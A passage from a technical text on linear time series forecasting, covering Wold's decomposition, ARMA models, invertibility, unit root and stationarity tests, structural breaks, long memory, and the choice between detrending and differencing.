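The first bracket contains only future innovations, and their best linear forecast is zero. The forecaster knows everything else. The forecast is therefore μ plus the second bracket plus dₙ₊ₕ, and its error variance is

σ²(1 + ψ₁² + … + ψₕ₋₁²).

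With ψⱼ = 0.8ʲ, the second bracket is 0.8ʰ(εₙ + 0.8εₙ₋₁ + …), or 0.8ʰ times the latest deviation from the mean. This term and the error variance, 9 × (1 + 0.64 + … + 0.64ʰ⁻¹), agree with the results in the previous section.

As the forecast horizon h increases, the forecast error variance of any stationary series rises towards σ² times the sum of all the squared moving-average weights, at a speed that depends on those weights.

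The weights also determine how a forecaster should revise earlier forecasts. Suppose the next value is 61 instead of the forecast 58, an innovation of 3. The forecast for the following date then rises by ψ₁ × 3 = 2.4, from 56.4 to 58.8. Applying the AR(1) equation to 61 gives the same number.

Forecast errors more than one step ahead are autocorrelated. Successive two-step errors, εₙ₊₂ + 0.8εₙ₊₁ and εₙ₊₃ + 0.8εₙ₊₂, share the innovation εₙ₊₂, and their correlation is 0.8/1.64, or about one half. Runs of two-step errors with the same sign are therefore normal even for a correct model. Autocorrelated one-step errors, by contrast, show that the forecast has missed some linear dependence.

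### ARMA models as approximations

No finite record is long enough to estimate infinitely many unrelated weights. Autoregressions solve the problem by tying the weights together, as when the single number 0.8 determines all of them in the numerical example. An autoregressive moving-average model, or ARMA(p, q), combines p past values with q past shocks. The simplest is the ARMA(1,1),

xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁,

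whose weights are 1, φ + θ, φ(φ + θ), φ²(φ + θ) and so on. With φ = 0.8 and θ = −0.3 they are 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.32, …. A pure moving average would need 18 separate parameters to reproduce the weights of at least 0.01 on past shocks.

The general method approximates an infinite polynomial by a ratio of two finite ones. Let L stand for a shift back by one step, so that Lxₜ = xₜ₋₁. The ARMA(1,1) is then (1 − φL)xₜ = (1 + θL)εₜ, and

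(1 + θL)/(1 − φL) = 1 + (φ + θ)L + φ(φ + θ)L² + ….

Adding terms to the numerator and denominator lets the ratio produce more complicated patterns of weights. An ARMA model can approximate any stationary series without a predictable part as closely as one likes. If the infinite sum is cut off after q past innovations, the omitted part has variance σ²(ψ²_{q+1} + ψ²_{q+2} + …), which goes to zero as q grows. But for some of these series no finite ARMA model is exact, so Triacca's conclusion that any such series "has an ARMA representation" is too strong.

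Christiano identifies two ways in which ARMA models are narrower than Wold's theorem. The models leave out dₜ, and their weights eventually decay geometrically, like 0.8ʲ. The theorem requires only that the squared weights have a finite sum, so the weights may fall much more slowly. The weights 1/j, for instance, meet this condition even though they add up to infinity.

Slowly falling weights give a series long memory. Bingham (2011), in *Szegö's Theorem and its Probabilistic Descendants*, describes a class of series in which the weights, the autocovariances and the coefficients on past values all fall like powers of the lag. In one such series, the weights fall like 1/j^0.75 and the autocovariances like 1/√j, the slow rate that made the sample mean so imprecise in the previous section. At lag 100 such a weight is still about 0.03, whereas 0.8ʲ falls to that level by about lag 16. In the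 numerical example, a moving average with ten past shocks leaves out less than 1% of the variance. With weights of exactly 1/j^0.75, a moving average would need about 3,000 past shocks to leave out so little.

An ARMA model fitted to such a series may forecast well over short horizons, but its long-range forecasts return to the mean too quickly. Long memory matters in practice. Bingham mentions the hydrologist Hurst's studies of the flow of the Nile, and Christiano cites evidence of long memory in aggregate economic activity and price indices, and strong evidence in the volatility of asset prices and exchange rates. One remedy is fractional differencing, which adds one parameter to an ARMA model to control the slow decay.

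### Invertibility

Different moving averages can have the same autocovariances. Saylor Academy's *MA Model Examples* gives the case of an MA(1) with θ = 0.5 and another with θ = 2. The lag-one autocorrelation θ/(1 + θ²) is 0.4 for both. To make the variances equal as well, the shocks must differ in size:

xₜ = εₜ + 0.5εₜ₋₁ with Var(εₜ) = 4

xₜ = ηₜ + 2ηₜ₋₁ with Var(ηₜ) = 1

Both models have γ₀ = 5, γ₁ = 2 and zero autocovariances beyond lag one. *Stat774 HW08*, a solved exercise from a statistics course, proves that models with parameters θ and 1/θ always have the same autocovariances after rescaling the shock variance. If the shocks are normally distributed, the two models imply the same distribution for the data, so no amount of data could distinguish them.

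Only the model with θ = 0.5 has the forecast errors as its shocks. Solving it for the latest shock gives

εₜ = xₜ − 0.5xₜ₋₁ + 0.25xₜ₋₂ − 0.125xₜ₋₃ + …,

where the weights shrink, so present and past values reveal εₜ. For θ = 2 the same substitution gives the weights 1, −2, 4, −8, …, which explode. A mistake of 0.1 in an old shock would grow to more than 100 after ten steps. The series does determine ηₜ, but through its future:

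ηₜ = ½xₜ₊₁ − ¼xₜ₊₂ + ⅛xₜ₊₃ − ….

A forecaster at date t doesn't have these values. The variance of ηₜ, which is 1, therefore understates the error variance of the best linear forecast, which is 4.

A moving average is invertible if its present and past values determine its latest shock. An MA(1) is invertible when θ is between −1 and 1. With longer moving averages, more models share the same autocovariances. Pollock's *MA Processes with Common Autocovariances* starts from an MA(2) with weights 1, 5/6 and 1/6 and a shock variance of 36, and finds three others that also have a variance of 62 and autocovariances of 35 and 6 at the first two lags.

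| Weights on the present and two past shocks | Shock variance | Invertible |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5/6, 1/6 | 36 | Yes |
| 1, 7/3, 2/3 | 9 | No |
| 1, 7/2, 3/2 | 4 | No |
| 1, 5, 6 | 1 | No |

The invertible model has the largest shock variance, and this is the true one-step error variance of the best linear forecast for all four.

Ku and Seneta (2014), in *Explicit Form of Coefficients in any MA(2) Process*, warn that statistical software fits the invertible version even when a non-invertible process produced the data, and doubt that forecasts from the fitted model are appropriate in that case. Linear forecasts are unaffected, since the best linear forecast depends only on the mean and the autocovariances, which the two versions share. The difference does matter for interpreting the shocks. In an example from Mikusheva and Schrimpf, a model contains only money and output, but a central bank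 looks at many other variables when it sets policy, so the model's forecast errors may not be the bank's policy shocks.

### The smallest one-step error

A formula named after Kolmogorov and Szegő gives σ² directly from the autocovariances, without first finding the weights. It uses the spectrum, which divides the variance of a series among waves of different frequencies. If the autocovariances fall fast enough, the spectrum is

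w(λ) = γ₀ + 2γ₁cos(λ) + 2γ₂cos(2λ) + …

for frequencies λ from 0 to π. Small λ corresponds to slow swings, and λ = π to a wave that reverses at every step. The cosines average to zero, so the ordinary average of w over all frequencies is the variance γ₀. The smallest one-step error variance is the geometric average:

σ² = exp[(1/π) × the integral of ln w(λ) from 0 to π].

White noise has the same variance at every frequency. As TU Berlin's *Linear Prediction and Kolmogorov-Szego* explains, the ordinary and geometric averages of its spectrum are therefore equal, and past values don't help predict the next one. The more uneven the spectrum, the further the geometric average falls below the ordinary one. In the numerical example, the spectrum is w(λ) = 9/(1.64 − 1.6cos(λ)), which falls from 225 at the lowest frequency to 2.8 at the highest. Its ordinary average is 25 and its geometric average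 is 9.

Kolmogorov's work also gives σ² as a product that shows what each additional past value contributes. The partial autocorrelation rₙ is the correlation between two values n steps apart after removing the linear influence of the values between them. It equals the weight on the oldest value in the best linear forecast from n values. Bingham shows that every extra value multiplies the error variance by 1 − rₙ², so that

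σ² = γ₀(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)….

For the AR(1), the first partial autocorrelation is r₁ = 0.8 and the rest are zero, so the error variance is 25 × (1 − 0.8²) = 25 × 0.36 = 9. For the overlapping two-month returns, the partial autocorrelations are 1/2, −1/3, 1/4, −1/5 and so on, so using a third past value lowers the error variance from 67% to 62.5% of the total variance.

If w is zero over a whole band of frequencies, the average of its logarithm is minus infinity and σ² is zero. A series with no fast swings is therefore perfectly predictable from its infinite past, even if it isn't a sum of a few regular waves. *On asymptotic behavior of the prediction error* (2021) studies how the error behaves for such series as the forecaster uses more of the past. This case isn't a practical concern with real data, because measurement errors that are white noise with variance v add v to the spectrum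 at every frequency, so σ² can't be less than v.

### Uncorrelated but dependent innovations

The formula gives the smallest error among linear forecasts. Wold's theorem shows that the innovations are uncorrelated, but they may still depend on each other, in which case a non-linear forecast can have a smaller error.

In the non-invertible model xₜ = ηₜ + 2ηₜ₋₁, where each ηₜ is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the series takes the values 3, 1, −1 and −3, and each value determines both shocks. If the latest value is 1, then ηₜ must be −1 and ηₜ₋₁ must be +1, so the next value will be −3 or −1. The conditional mean is −2, with an error variance of 1, whereas the best linear forecast has an error variance of 4, even if it uses the infinite past.

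The invertible model xₜ = εₜ + 0.5εₜ₋₁, with independent shocks of +2 or −2, takes the same four values with the same autocovariances. In this model, however, a 1 is followed by 3 or −1. We could therefore distinguish the models by counting which values follow each 1, but not by comparing their autocorrelations.

An even more extreme series follows the rule Xₜ₊₁ = 2Xₜ² − 1, starting from the cosine of an angle drawn at random between 0 and π. All its autocorrelations are zero, so Wold's theorem treats every value as an innovation and the best linear forecast is always 0. But the rule predicts the next value exactly: after 0.6 comes 2 × 0.36 − 1 = −0.28. Gerencsér and colleagues note that linear models can't distinguish one white noise from another, and here this means that they can't distinguish pure noise from a series with no new randomness at all. (Even the exact rule soon fails over several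 steps if the latest value is slightly wrong, because small errors roughly double at each step.)

Dependent innovations can also matter when the linear forecast is the conditional mean. Mikusheva and Schrimpf discuss a series of zeros and ones whose next value depends only on the current value. Suppose that a 1 follows a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 follows a 0 with probability 0.5. The conditional mean is then the linear function 0.5 + 0.4yₜ₋₁, and the Wold weights are 0.4ʲ. But the error variance is 0.09 after a 1 and 0.25 after a 0. The weights and the single variance σ² don't show this difference, which is clear from the two probabilities.

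### Series without stationarity

The mathematician Harald Cramér, who had supervised Wold's thesis, extended the decomposition to non-stationary series. He described the result in 1959 and returned to such series in a 1961 paper. Cramér, in *On the linear prediction problem for certain stochastic processes*, considers any series with finite variances and mean zero at every date. Unless the past always predicts it perfectly, it still equals a weighted sum of uncorrelated innovations plus a perfectly predictable part. In the notation used here,

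xₜ = ψ₀(t)εₜ + ψ₁(t)εₜ₋₁ + ψ₂(t)εₜ₋₂ + … + dₜ.

The weights now depend on the date t as well as on the lag. Innovations may even be absent at some dates, at which the past predicts the new value exactly. If each innovation is scaled to have variance 1, the h-step error variance at the target date n + h is

ψ₀(n + h)² + ψ₁(n + h)² + … + ψₕ₋₁(n + h)².

A moving-average form doesn't require stationarity, but stationarity keeps the weights the same in the future as in the past. Suppose φ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in the numerical example. Just before the change, the weights on the present and past shocks are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, …. At the second date under the new value, they are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.2, 0.16, …, a mixture of the old and new patterns, and the mixture is different again at the next date.

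A forecaster can't estimate such weights from one history without further assumptions, just as one can't estimate covariances that differ for each pair of dates. The error variance above also depends on the weights at a future date. *A unified theory for ARMA models with varying coefficients* (2021) gives explicit formulas for the weights in terms of the coefficients at each date, but a forecaster who doesn't know the future coefficients must assume something about them, for example that they change only slowly.

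For a stationary series without a predictable part, the autocovariances, the spectrum, and the Wold weights together with σ² each determine the other two. Olhede (2024), in *Dependence in Space & Time*, observes that without stationarity these descriptions have a clear interpretation only in special cases, and that moving between them is never easy.

### The history of linear prediction

According to Stockholm University's *A brief history of time series analysis*, Yule and Walker were the first to apply autoregressive models to data, in the 1920s and 1930s. In 1927 Eugen Slutsky showed that summing purely random numbers over a moving window can produce waves resembling business cycles. Both autoregressions and moving averages could therefore explain irregular cycles without assuming a fixed period.

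Aleksandr Khinchin supplied a general theory of stationary processes in 1934. Wold, then a student in Cramér's group in Stockholm, connected this theory with the models of Yule and others in his 1938 thesis. Bingham traces Wold's decomposition to earlier work, a 1929 result by John von Neumann, and traces the condition for a positive error variance to Gábor Szegő's 1920 and 1921 papers on approximating functions by polynomials.

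Kolmogorov published his formulas for the prediction error in 1941. During the Second World War, he and Norbert Wiener independently developed the theory of linear prediction and filtering. Wiener wanted to aim anti-aircraft guns automatically, which requires predicting where an aircraft will be. For decades afterwards, Bingham recalls, statisticians regarded time series as a subject only for experts. This changed in 1970, when George Box and Gwilym Jenkins published a book with a practical procedure for choosing, fitting and checking ARMA models.

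## Checking a series for stationarity and removing trends

The procedure of Box and Jenkins works only for series that are stationary or that a simple transformation makes stationary. A forecaster with a real record therefore has to check it first, usually in this order:

1. Plot the series.
2. Look at the sample autocorrelations.
3. Test for a unit root and for stationarity.
4. If necessary, transform the series by taking logarithms, subtracting a trend or taking differences.
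5. Repeat the checks on the transformed series.

Standard software makes each step easy to carry out. The results are harder to interpret, because quite different processes can produce the same record.

### The plot and the sample autocorrelations

A plot of the series against time can show a trend, a sudden jump, swings that grow wider, or peaks in the same month every year. It can also reveal mistakes in the record, such as an unnoticed change in the unit of measurement.

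The sample autocorrelations show how quickly the dependence fades. For white noise, about 95% of them lie within 1.96/√n of zero, or about 0.2 for 100 observations, and most software draws this band on the graph. In the numerical example, the true autocorrelations fall from 0.8 at lag one to 0.11 at lag ten. A trend makes the sample autocorrelations fall much more slowly. For a straight line recorded at 100 dates, they are 0.97 at lag one and 0.70 at lag ten, although the line has no random component. A random walk usually produces a similarly slow decline, and so can a series whose mean has shifted. A slow decline therefore suggests that the series is not stationary, but it doesn't identify the cause. Seasonality is easier to recognise because in monthly data it produces peaks at lags 12, 24 and 36.

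### The augmented Dickey–Fuller test

In 1979 the statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published a test for a unit root that is still in wide use. It starts from the AR(1) equation Yₜ = c + φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ. Subtracting Yₜ₋₁ from both sides gives

ΔYₜ = c + πYₜ₋₁ + εₜ, with π = φ − 1,

where ΔYₜ = Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁ is the change from one step to the next. In a random walk π is zero, so the current level doesn't help to predict the next change. In a stationary AR(1) π is negative, so the series tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low. The equation for the numerical example is ΔYₜ = 10 − 0.2Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, and the expected change after a value of 60 is −2. The null hypothesis of the test is a unit root, π = 0, and the alternative is π < 0.

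The augmented version, or ADF test, adds lagged changes and, if the plot shows a trend, a trend term:

ΔYₜ = c + bt + πYₜ₋₁ + δ₁ΔYₜ₋₁ + … + δₖΔYₜ₋ₖ + εₜ.

The lagged changes account for short-run autocorrelation, which would otherwise stay in the errors and distort the test. Including too many makes the test less likely to detect stationarity. The trend term allows for a series that is stationary around a trend. Without it, the regression can reproduce lasting growth only through a unit root with a constant upward step, so the test would rarely reject a unit root for such a series.

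The test statistic is the estimate of π divided by its standard error. This ratio tends to be negative even for a random walk, because any finite record lies partly above and partly below its own average and so appears to return to it. The usual one-sided 5% critical value, −1.65, would therefore lead us to reject a true unit root far too often. For 100 observations, the correct value is about −2.9 if the regression includes a constant and about −3.45 if it also includes a trend.

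The test has low power near a unit root, so it often fails to reject a unit root when φ is slightly below 1. With 100 observations and no trend term, it rejects in more than four out of five series if φ = 0.8, about a third if φ = 0.9, and about one in eight if φ = 0.95. At φ = 0.95, a deviation from the mean takes about 14 steps to shrink by half. A series of 100 steps therefore contains only a few returns to the mean, and a random walk can easily produce as many by chance.

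As when estimating the mean, only measuring over a longer period makes a large difference. Measuring more often over the same period hardly helps, because the record still covers the same number of returns to the mean.

### The KPSS test

In the ADF test, failing to reject a unit root may just mean that the record is short. In 1992 Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin published a test with the opposite null hypothesis, that the series is stationary around a mean or a trend. It adds up the deviations e₁, e₂, … from the sample mean, or from a fitted trend line, as running totals Sₜ = e₁ + … + eₜ. The statistic is

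(S₁² + S₂² + … + Sₙ²)/(n²ω²),

where ω² is an estimate of the long-run variance γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …. In a stationary series, positive and negative deviations soon cancel, so the totals stay fairly small. A random walk spends long stretches on one side of its average, and the totals become very large. The KPSS test rejects stationarity at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 0.46, or 0.15 when the deviations are from a trend.

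The difficult part is estimating the long-run variance, ω². In the numerical example it is 225, nine times the ordinary variance of 25, so a forecaster who left out the autocovariances would get a statistic about nine times too large and would usually reject stationarity wrongly. But estimating many autocovariances from a short record also introduces errors. *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models* (Diebold and Kilian, 1999) cites research showing that tests of this type reject far too often in finite samples, and that conventional corrections cannot fix the problem.

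The two tests have opposite null hypotheses, so "not rejected" means something different in each. Using both, with the same choice of mean or trend, gives four possible combinations of results.

| ADF test (null: unit root) | KPSS test (null: stationary) | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Does not reject | The record supports stationarity around the mean or trend |
| Does not reject | Rejects | The record supports a unit root, but a break can give the same result |
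| Does not reject | Does not reject | The record contains too little information to decide |
| Rejects | Rejects | Neither simple description fits; long memory, a break or a badly estimated ω² may be responsible |

### Breaks that look like unit roots

During the 1980s many economists came to believe, based on test results, that most economic series have unit roots. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, offered another explanation of those results. Perron showed that the standard tests cannot reject a unit root, even with unlimited data, when a series is stationary around a trend whose level or slope changes once.

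This happens because the test regression contains only one straight trend. After a crash that permanently lowers the level, the series never returns to the old line, so a unit root, under which shocks are permanent, describes it better than stationary fluctuations around that line. A unit root and a broken trend lead to very different forecasts, because a unit root implies that every future shock will be permanent, whereas a broken trend implies that only the crash was.

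Perron therefore built tests that allow one change in the trend under both hypotheses. He placed a change in level at the crash of 1929 for a collection of long US series, and he placed a change in slope after the oil shock of 1973 for postwar US output. With these changes included, the tests rejected a unit root for most of the series. According to Perron, the crash and the oil shock were the only shocks with lasting effects.

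This conclusion depends on knowing the break dates in advance. An analyst who picks a date after looking at the plot will find more apparent breaks than one who picks it beforehand, so the critical values must allow for that. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* searched over possible dates in the postwar output of seven industrial countries. It did not reject a unit root for five of them, including the United States, although the results for Japan suggested stationarity around a shifted trend.

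Testing for breaks first doesn't fully solve the problem, because the analyst would already need to know whether the series has a unit root, and testing for that requires knowing about the breaks. The usual break test fits separate regressions before and after every possible break date and uses the largest improvement in fit as its statistic. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, explain that the standard theory for these tests assumes data without a unit root, or data differenced to remove it.

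*Market Sensitivities and Growth Differentials Across Australian Housing Markets* (Sijp, 2025) uses a "mining factor", roughly the gap between log house prices in Perth, where mining dominates the economy, and in Sydney. The ADF test does not reject a unit root in this gap (p = 0.31). Sijp attributes this to breaks around the mining boom, which a search algorithm places in 2005, 2015 and 2016, and models the gap as stationary.

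The tests don't confirm this explanation. In the four periods separated by the breaks, the p-values are 0.98, 0.84, 1.00 and 0.09, so the test doesn't reject a unit root at the 5% level in any of them. Splitting the record also leaves short pieces, one only about a year long, in which the test has very little power. Sijp chooses a stationary model for an economic reason rather than because of the test results. The national price index already accounts for the common trend.

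The choice affects the forecasts. After ten years, the 95% range from Sijp's stationary model extends by a factor of 1.70 in either direction. Including the three breaks reduces that factor to 1.57. The narrower range requires the forecaster to know which regime will hold over the next ten years, and it does not allow for another boom.

### Long memory, location shifts and unit roots

Long memory also makes stationarity harder to check. In a stationary long-memory series, the autocorrelations fall like j^(2d−1) as the lag j grows, where the memory parameter d lies between 0 and ½. A stationary AR(1) has d = 0 and a random walk has d = 1. A series with ½ ≤ d < 1 is non-stationary, although the effects of shocks still fade slowly.

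Diebold and Inoue (1999), in *Long Memory and Structural Change*, showed how a few location shifts can imitate any of these values. Their simplest model is

Yₜ = μₜ + εₜ, with μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + vₜ,

where εₜ is noise and vₜ is usually zero. With a small probability p, however, vₜ is a random number with variance s², and the mean shifts permanently.

Their argument uses how fast the variance of a sum grows. For a series with memory parameter d, the variance of the sum of n values grows like n^(2d+1). The sum of the shifts, v₁ + … + vₙ, has variance pns². If p shrinks in proportion to n^(2d−2) as records get longer, this variance is proportional to n^(2d−1), which is the rate for a memory parameter of d − 1. Adding up the shifts to obtain the mean μₜ raises the parameter by 1, to d. For d = ½, p falls like 1/n, so the expected number of shifts is the same at any record length. The calculation describes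 what a record looks like when it contains only a few shifts. Diebold and Inoue don't suggest that real shift probabilities depend on the length of the record.

They then simulated 10,000 histories for each of many settings, with a fixed shift probability p in each setting. With 1,000 observations and p = 0.001, each history had one shift on average. A standard test rejected d = 0 in 52% of the histories and d = 1 in 54%. Rejecting d = 1 is formally an error, because permanent shifts give the series a unit root, but the shifts were so rare that the test often failed to detect it.

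The other example is stationary. Its mean switches between 0 and 1 with a probability of only 0.0005 at each step. In one simulated record of 10,000 values, the estimate of d was 0.62, which would suggest a non-stationary series. The true value is 0, because the autocorrelations fall by a constant factor at each lag. They fall slowly because switches are rare, with about five on average in 10,000 observations.

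A high recent average leads to a different forecast in each case. With a unit root, the forecast stays near the latest value. With stationary long memory, it drifts slowly back towards the average of the whole record. After a location shift, it should settle at the new mean. Diebold and Inoue nevertheless warn against dismissing long memory as "spurious" whenever shifts may have caused it. In the cases they study, they regard long memory and shifts as different labels for the same phenomenon, and a long-memory model may still predict well. Their view is reasonable for short horizons, where the three forecasts are often close.

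Ould Haye and Philippe (2026), in *From nonstationarity to stationarity via 1/f noise*, propose a test whose null hypothesis covers unit roots, other series with d ≥ ½, and breaks or trends in the mean. The alternative is stationarity, with or without long memory. Their statistic combines two measures of slow movement:

- the squared difference between the averages of the first √n and the last √n values, relative to the sample variance;
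- the share of the variance in the slowest waves, multiplied by approximately the logarithm of n.

Both go to zero for a stationary series. At the boundary d = ½ the statistic has a known distribution, and for larger d it grows without limit. The test therefore classifies a series as stationary if the statistic is small. The test doesn't require an estimate of d.

With 500 observations and no other short-run dependence, the test recognised the series as stationary in all simulated histories when d = 0, in about 72% when d = 0.3, and in only about a third when d = 0.4. With 2,000 observations, the share at d = 0.4 rose to 54%. Adding short-run autocorrelation, with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5, reduced the share at d = 0.4 and 500 observations to 4%.

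The test also often missed modest breaks. When the mean rose by one standard deviation of the innovations halfway through the record and d was 0.1, the test wrongly classified 26% of records of 500 values as stationary, and 50% of records of 2,000. In theory this error disappears as the record grows, but for such a break the test statistic grows only as fast as the logarithm of the record's length. The test almost always detected a shift twice as large. Ould Haye and Philippe also tried an older test by the econometrician Peter Robinson, which in its basic form classified nearly all the series with the smaller break as stationary.

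### The dispute in hydrology

Hydrologists have argued about whether stationarity is a reasonable assumption at all. Engineers use past river flows to design dams and flood defences, for example by estimating the size of a flood that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. In 2008 the hydrologist Paul Milly and colleagues published an article titled "Stationarity Is Dead: Whither Water Management?"

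Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2014), in *Risks from dismissing stationarity*, give two reasons why many people had come to this view. Climate models project a future different from the present, and lengthening river flow records show upward or downward trends. An essay in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) sides with the critics, describing human-caused climate change as the opposite of a stationary process and objecting that floodplain zoning still relies on stationary concepts.

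Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, reply that a stationary process changes all the time, so change alone is no evidence against stationarity. They treat stationarity as a property of a model, not of a record, and would speak of non-stationarity only if the change can be predicted deterministically. In their view, models are for simulating the future, and because future changes are usually not predictable in this sense, they recommend stationary models that include the full range of variability. If a past change has a known cause, such as the growth of a city in the river's catchment, they recommend adjusting the old observations to future conditions and then using a stationary model.

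In *On critiques of “Stationarity is dead”*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) answered their critics, noting where they agreed and what was still in dispute. Serinaldi (2018) continued the argument in *Untenable nonstationarity*, questioning the practice of inferring non-stationarity in river records from statistical tests for trends.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari are right that a record alone is not enough to determine whether a process is stationary. A rise in river flow over fifty years may be part of a trend or of one slow swing in a long-memory process. However, their criterion of predictability is narrower than the definition of stationarity. By that definition, a process whose mean depends on the date is non-stationary, whether or not anyone can predict the mean.

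Whether to let the mean change in the model depends on how much one knows about the coming change. A trend fitted to the flow record alone is weak evidence, for the same reasons that unit roots and breaks are hard to identify. Physical knowledge of how warming affects the particular river would be a better reason to let the mean change.

### Logarithms, detrending and differencing

If the swings of a series grow in proportion to its level, the analyst usually takes logarithms first. A rise from 100 to 110 and a rise from 1,000 to 1,100 both become an increase of 0.095, and growth at a constant rate becomes a straight line. Applying the exponential function to the forecast returns it to the original units. If the errors are normally distributed, the result is the median of the future value. The mean is higher by a factor of exp(v/2), where v is the variance of the forecast error in logarithms.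 If the standard deviation of that error is 0.2, the mean is about 2% higher than the median.

Two common ways to remove a trend are detrending and differencing. Detrending fits a line β₀ + β₁t and subtracts it. The forecaster then predicts the deviations with an ARMA model and adds the extended line back. Differencing replaces the series with its changes, so a linear trend becomes a constant average change of β₁, and a random walk becomes white noise. To forecast the level, the forecaster adds the predicted changes to the latest value. An ARMA model for the differenced series is called an ARIMA model, where the "I" stands for "integrated".

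Seasonal differencing subtracts from each value the value for the same season a year earlier, which is Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁₂ in monthly data. It removes a fixed seasonal pattern and turns a trend of β₁ per month into a constant 12β₁. If the seasonal pattern never changes, subtracting each month's average from a detrended series also removes it.

Neither detrending nor differencing removes a change in the variance of the shocks or in φ. But differencing turns a lasting jump in the level into a single large change, which is one reason it can protect forecasts against breaks.

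### Fixed trends and random walks

A series is trend-stationary if subtracting a fixed trend makes it stationary, and difference-stationary if it has a unit root that differencing removes. Both kinds can grow steadily and may look the same over a short record, but their long-range forecasts differ greatly.

Suppose a series is the sum of a known trend and the AR(1) process from the numerical example. The standard deviation of its forecast error never exceeds 5. For a random walk with a known average step and shocks of standard deviation 3, the forecast error h steps ahead has a standard deviation of 3√h. The table shows how far the 95% interval extends on either side of the forecast.

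| Steps ahead | Fixed trend with AR(1) noise | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 18.6 |
| 25 | 9.8 | 29.4 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 58.8 |

The intervals are equally wide for the next value but differ in width by a factor of six after 100 steps. The forecasts also differ, since only the trend-stationary one returns to the trend line.

In practice the forecaster must also estimate the trend. If the trend line is fitted to 100 observations, uncertainty in the line roughly doubles the half-width 100 steps ahead, from 9.8 to about 18. For the random walk, the estimated average step has a standard error of 0.3, which adds up to 30 over 100 steps and widens the half-width from 58.8 to about 83.

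Assuming a fixed trend when the series is a random walk makes forecast intervals far too narrow. An interval of 9.8 on either side would contain the value 100 steps ahead only about a quarter of the time, even if its centre were right. The opposite mistake is less serious but still increases forecast error. If the series is trend-stationary, a random-walk forecast from the latest value has an error variance of 50 × (1 − 0.8ʰ) at h steps ahead. At long horizons this approaches 50, twice the correct forecast's error variance of 25, because the error includes the latest deviation from the trend as well as the future one.

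### Over-differencing

Differencing a series that is already stationary creates autocorrelation that wasn't there before. If Yₜ is white noise with variance σ², its change is ΔYₜ = εₜ − εₜ₋₁. Then

Var(ΔYₜ) = 2σ²

Cov(ΔYₜ, ΔYₜ₋₁) = Cov(εₜ − εₜ₋₁, εₜ₋₁ − εₜ₋₂) = −σ²

so the lag-one autocorrelation is −0.5, and all later ones are zero. A high value makes the latest change large and the next one small, since the following value is likely to be lower.

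The differenced series is an MA(1) with θ = −1, which is not invertible, so forecasting it well requires many past changes. The best linear forecast from p past changes has an error variance of σ²(p + 2)/(p + 1). This is 50% above the unavoidable σ² when p = 1 and still 9% above it when p = 10. A forecaster who ignores the autocorrelation introduced by differencing and predicts no change has an error variance of 2σ².

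A lag-one autocorrelation near −0.5 after differencing therefore suggests that the series has been differenced once too often. After seasonal differencing, a value near −0.5 at lag 12 suggests the same. Over-differencing is harder to detect in an AR(1) with high φ, because the lag-one autocorrelation after differencing is −(1 − φ)/2. In the numerical example this is only −0.1, well inside the ±0.2 band expected from white noise with 100 observations. Differencing also does little harm in this case, at least for the next step, where the no-change forecast has an average squared error of 10 instead of 9.

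The second round of checks should include the one-step forecast errors of the fitted model. The Ljung–Box test combines their squared autocorrelations at several lags into one statistic, and a large value shows that the model has missed some dependence. Passing the test doesn't prove the series is stationary. Sijp's model of the mining factor passes with a p-value of 0.84 for the first 12 lags, although the ADF test did not reject a unit root in the same series.

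### Testing before choosing a forecasting model

Because unit root tests are unreliable, a forecaster might prefer a fixed rule, such as always or never differencing. Diebold and Kilian compared these two rules with a third, differencing unless a Dickey–Fuller test rejects a unit root at the 5% level. They simulated AR(1) series around a linear trend, with settings based on postwar US output. The coefficient φ ranged from 0.5 to 1, the series had between 25 and 1,000 observations, and the forecasts reached up to 100 steps ahead. They ran 20,000 trials for each setting.

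Whether a fixed trend or differencing worked better depended on φ and the length of the record. When φ was 0.5, the model with a fixed trend gave better forecasts in every case. When φ was 0.99, differencing gave better forecasts until the record reached about 600 observations, even though the series had no unit root.

Differencing can forecast better even when it is the wrong model, because least squares underestimates φ in short records. If φ is 0.97 and the forecaster also estimates a trend from 100 observations, the average estimate of φ is only about 0.9. The half-life of a deviation appears to be about 7 steps instead of 23, so the forecast returns to the trend much too soon. Occasionally the estimate exceeds 1 and the forecasts explode. Differencing fixes φ at 1, which is slightly too high but avoids both problems. Diebold and Kilian also tried replacing only the explosive forecasts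 with those of the differenced model. This made the trend model much more accurate in small samples but did not change their general conclusions.

Testing first was at least as good as always differencing for almost all record lengths and horizons. When φ was close to 1, the test rarely rejected a unit root, so the two rules usually gave the same forecasts. When φ was much lower, the test usually rejected, which avoided harmful differencing. The test's low power near a unit root did little harm because differencing works well there anyway.

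For quarterly records of 80 to 200 observations and horizons of up to 16 quarters, testing first gave more accurate forecasts than never differencing if φ was at least 0.97, less accurate forecasts if φ was 0.9, and equally accurate forecasts if φ was 0.5. At φ = 0.9, the test often failed to reject a unit root even though the record was long enough to estimate the trend model reasonably well. A more powerful test would improve forecasts there, but could make them worse in cases where wrongly differencing improves accuracy.

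Diebold and Kilian recommend testing first for nearly all trending macroeconomic series, because estimates of φ in quarterly data are typically above 0.97 and are probably too low. Their evidence is strong for the processes they simulated, but those processes had only one lag and a single unbroken trend. They suggested that a trend made of several straight pieces might forecast better.

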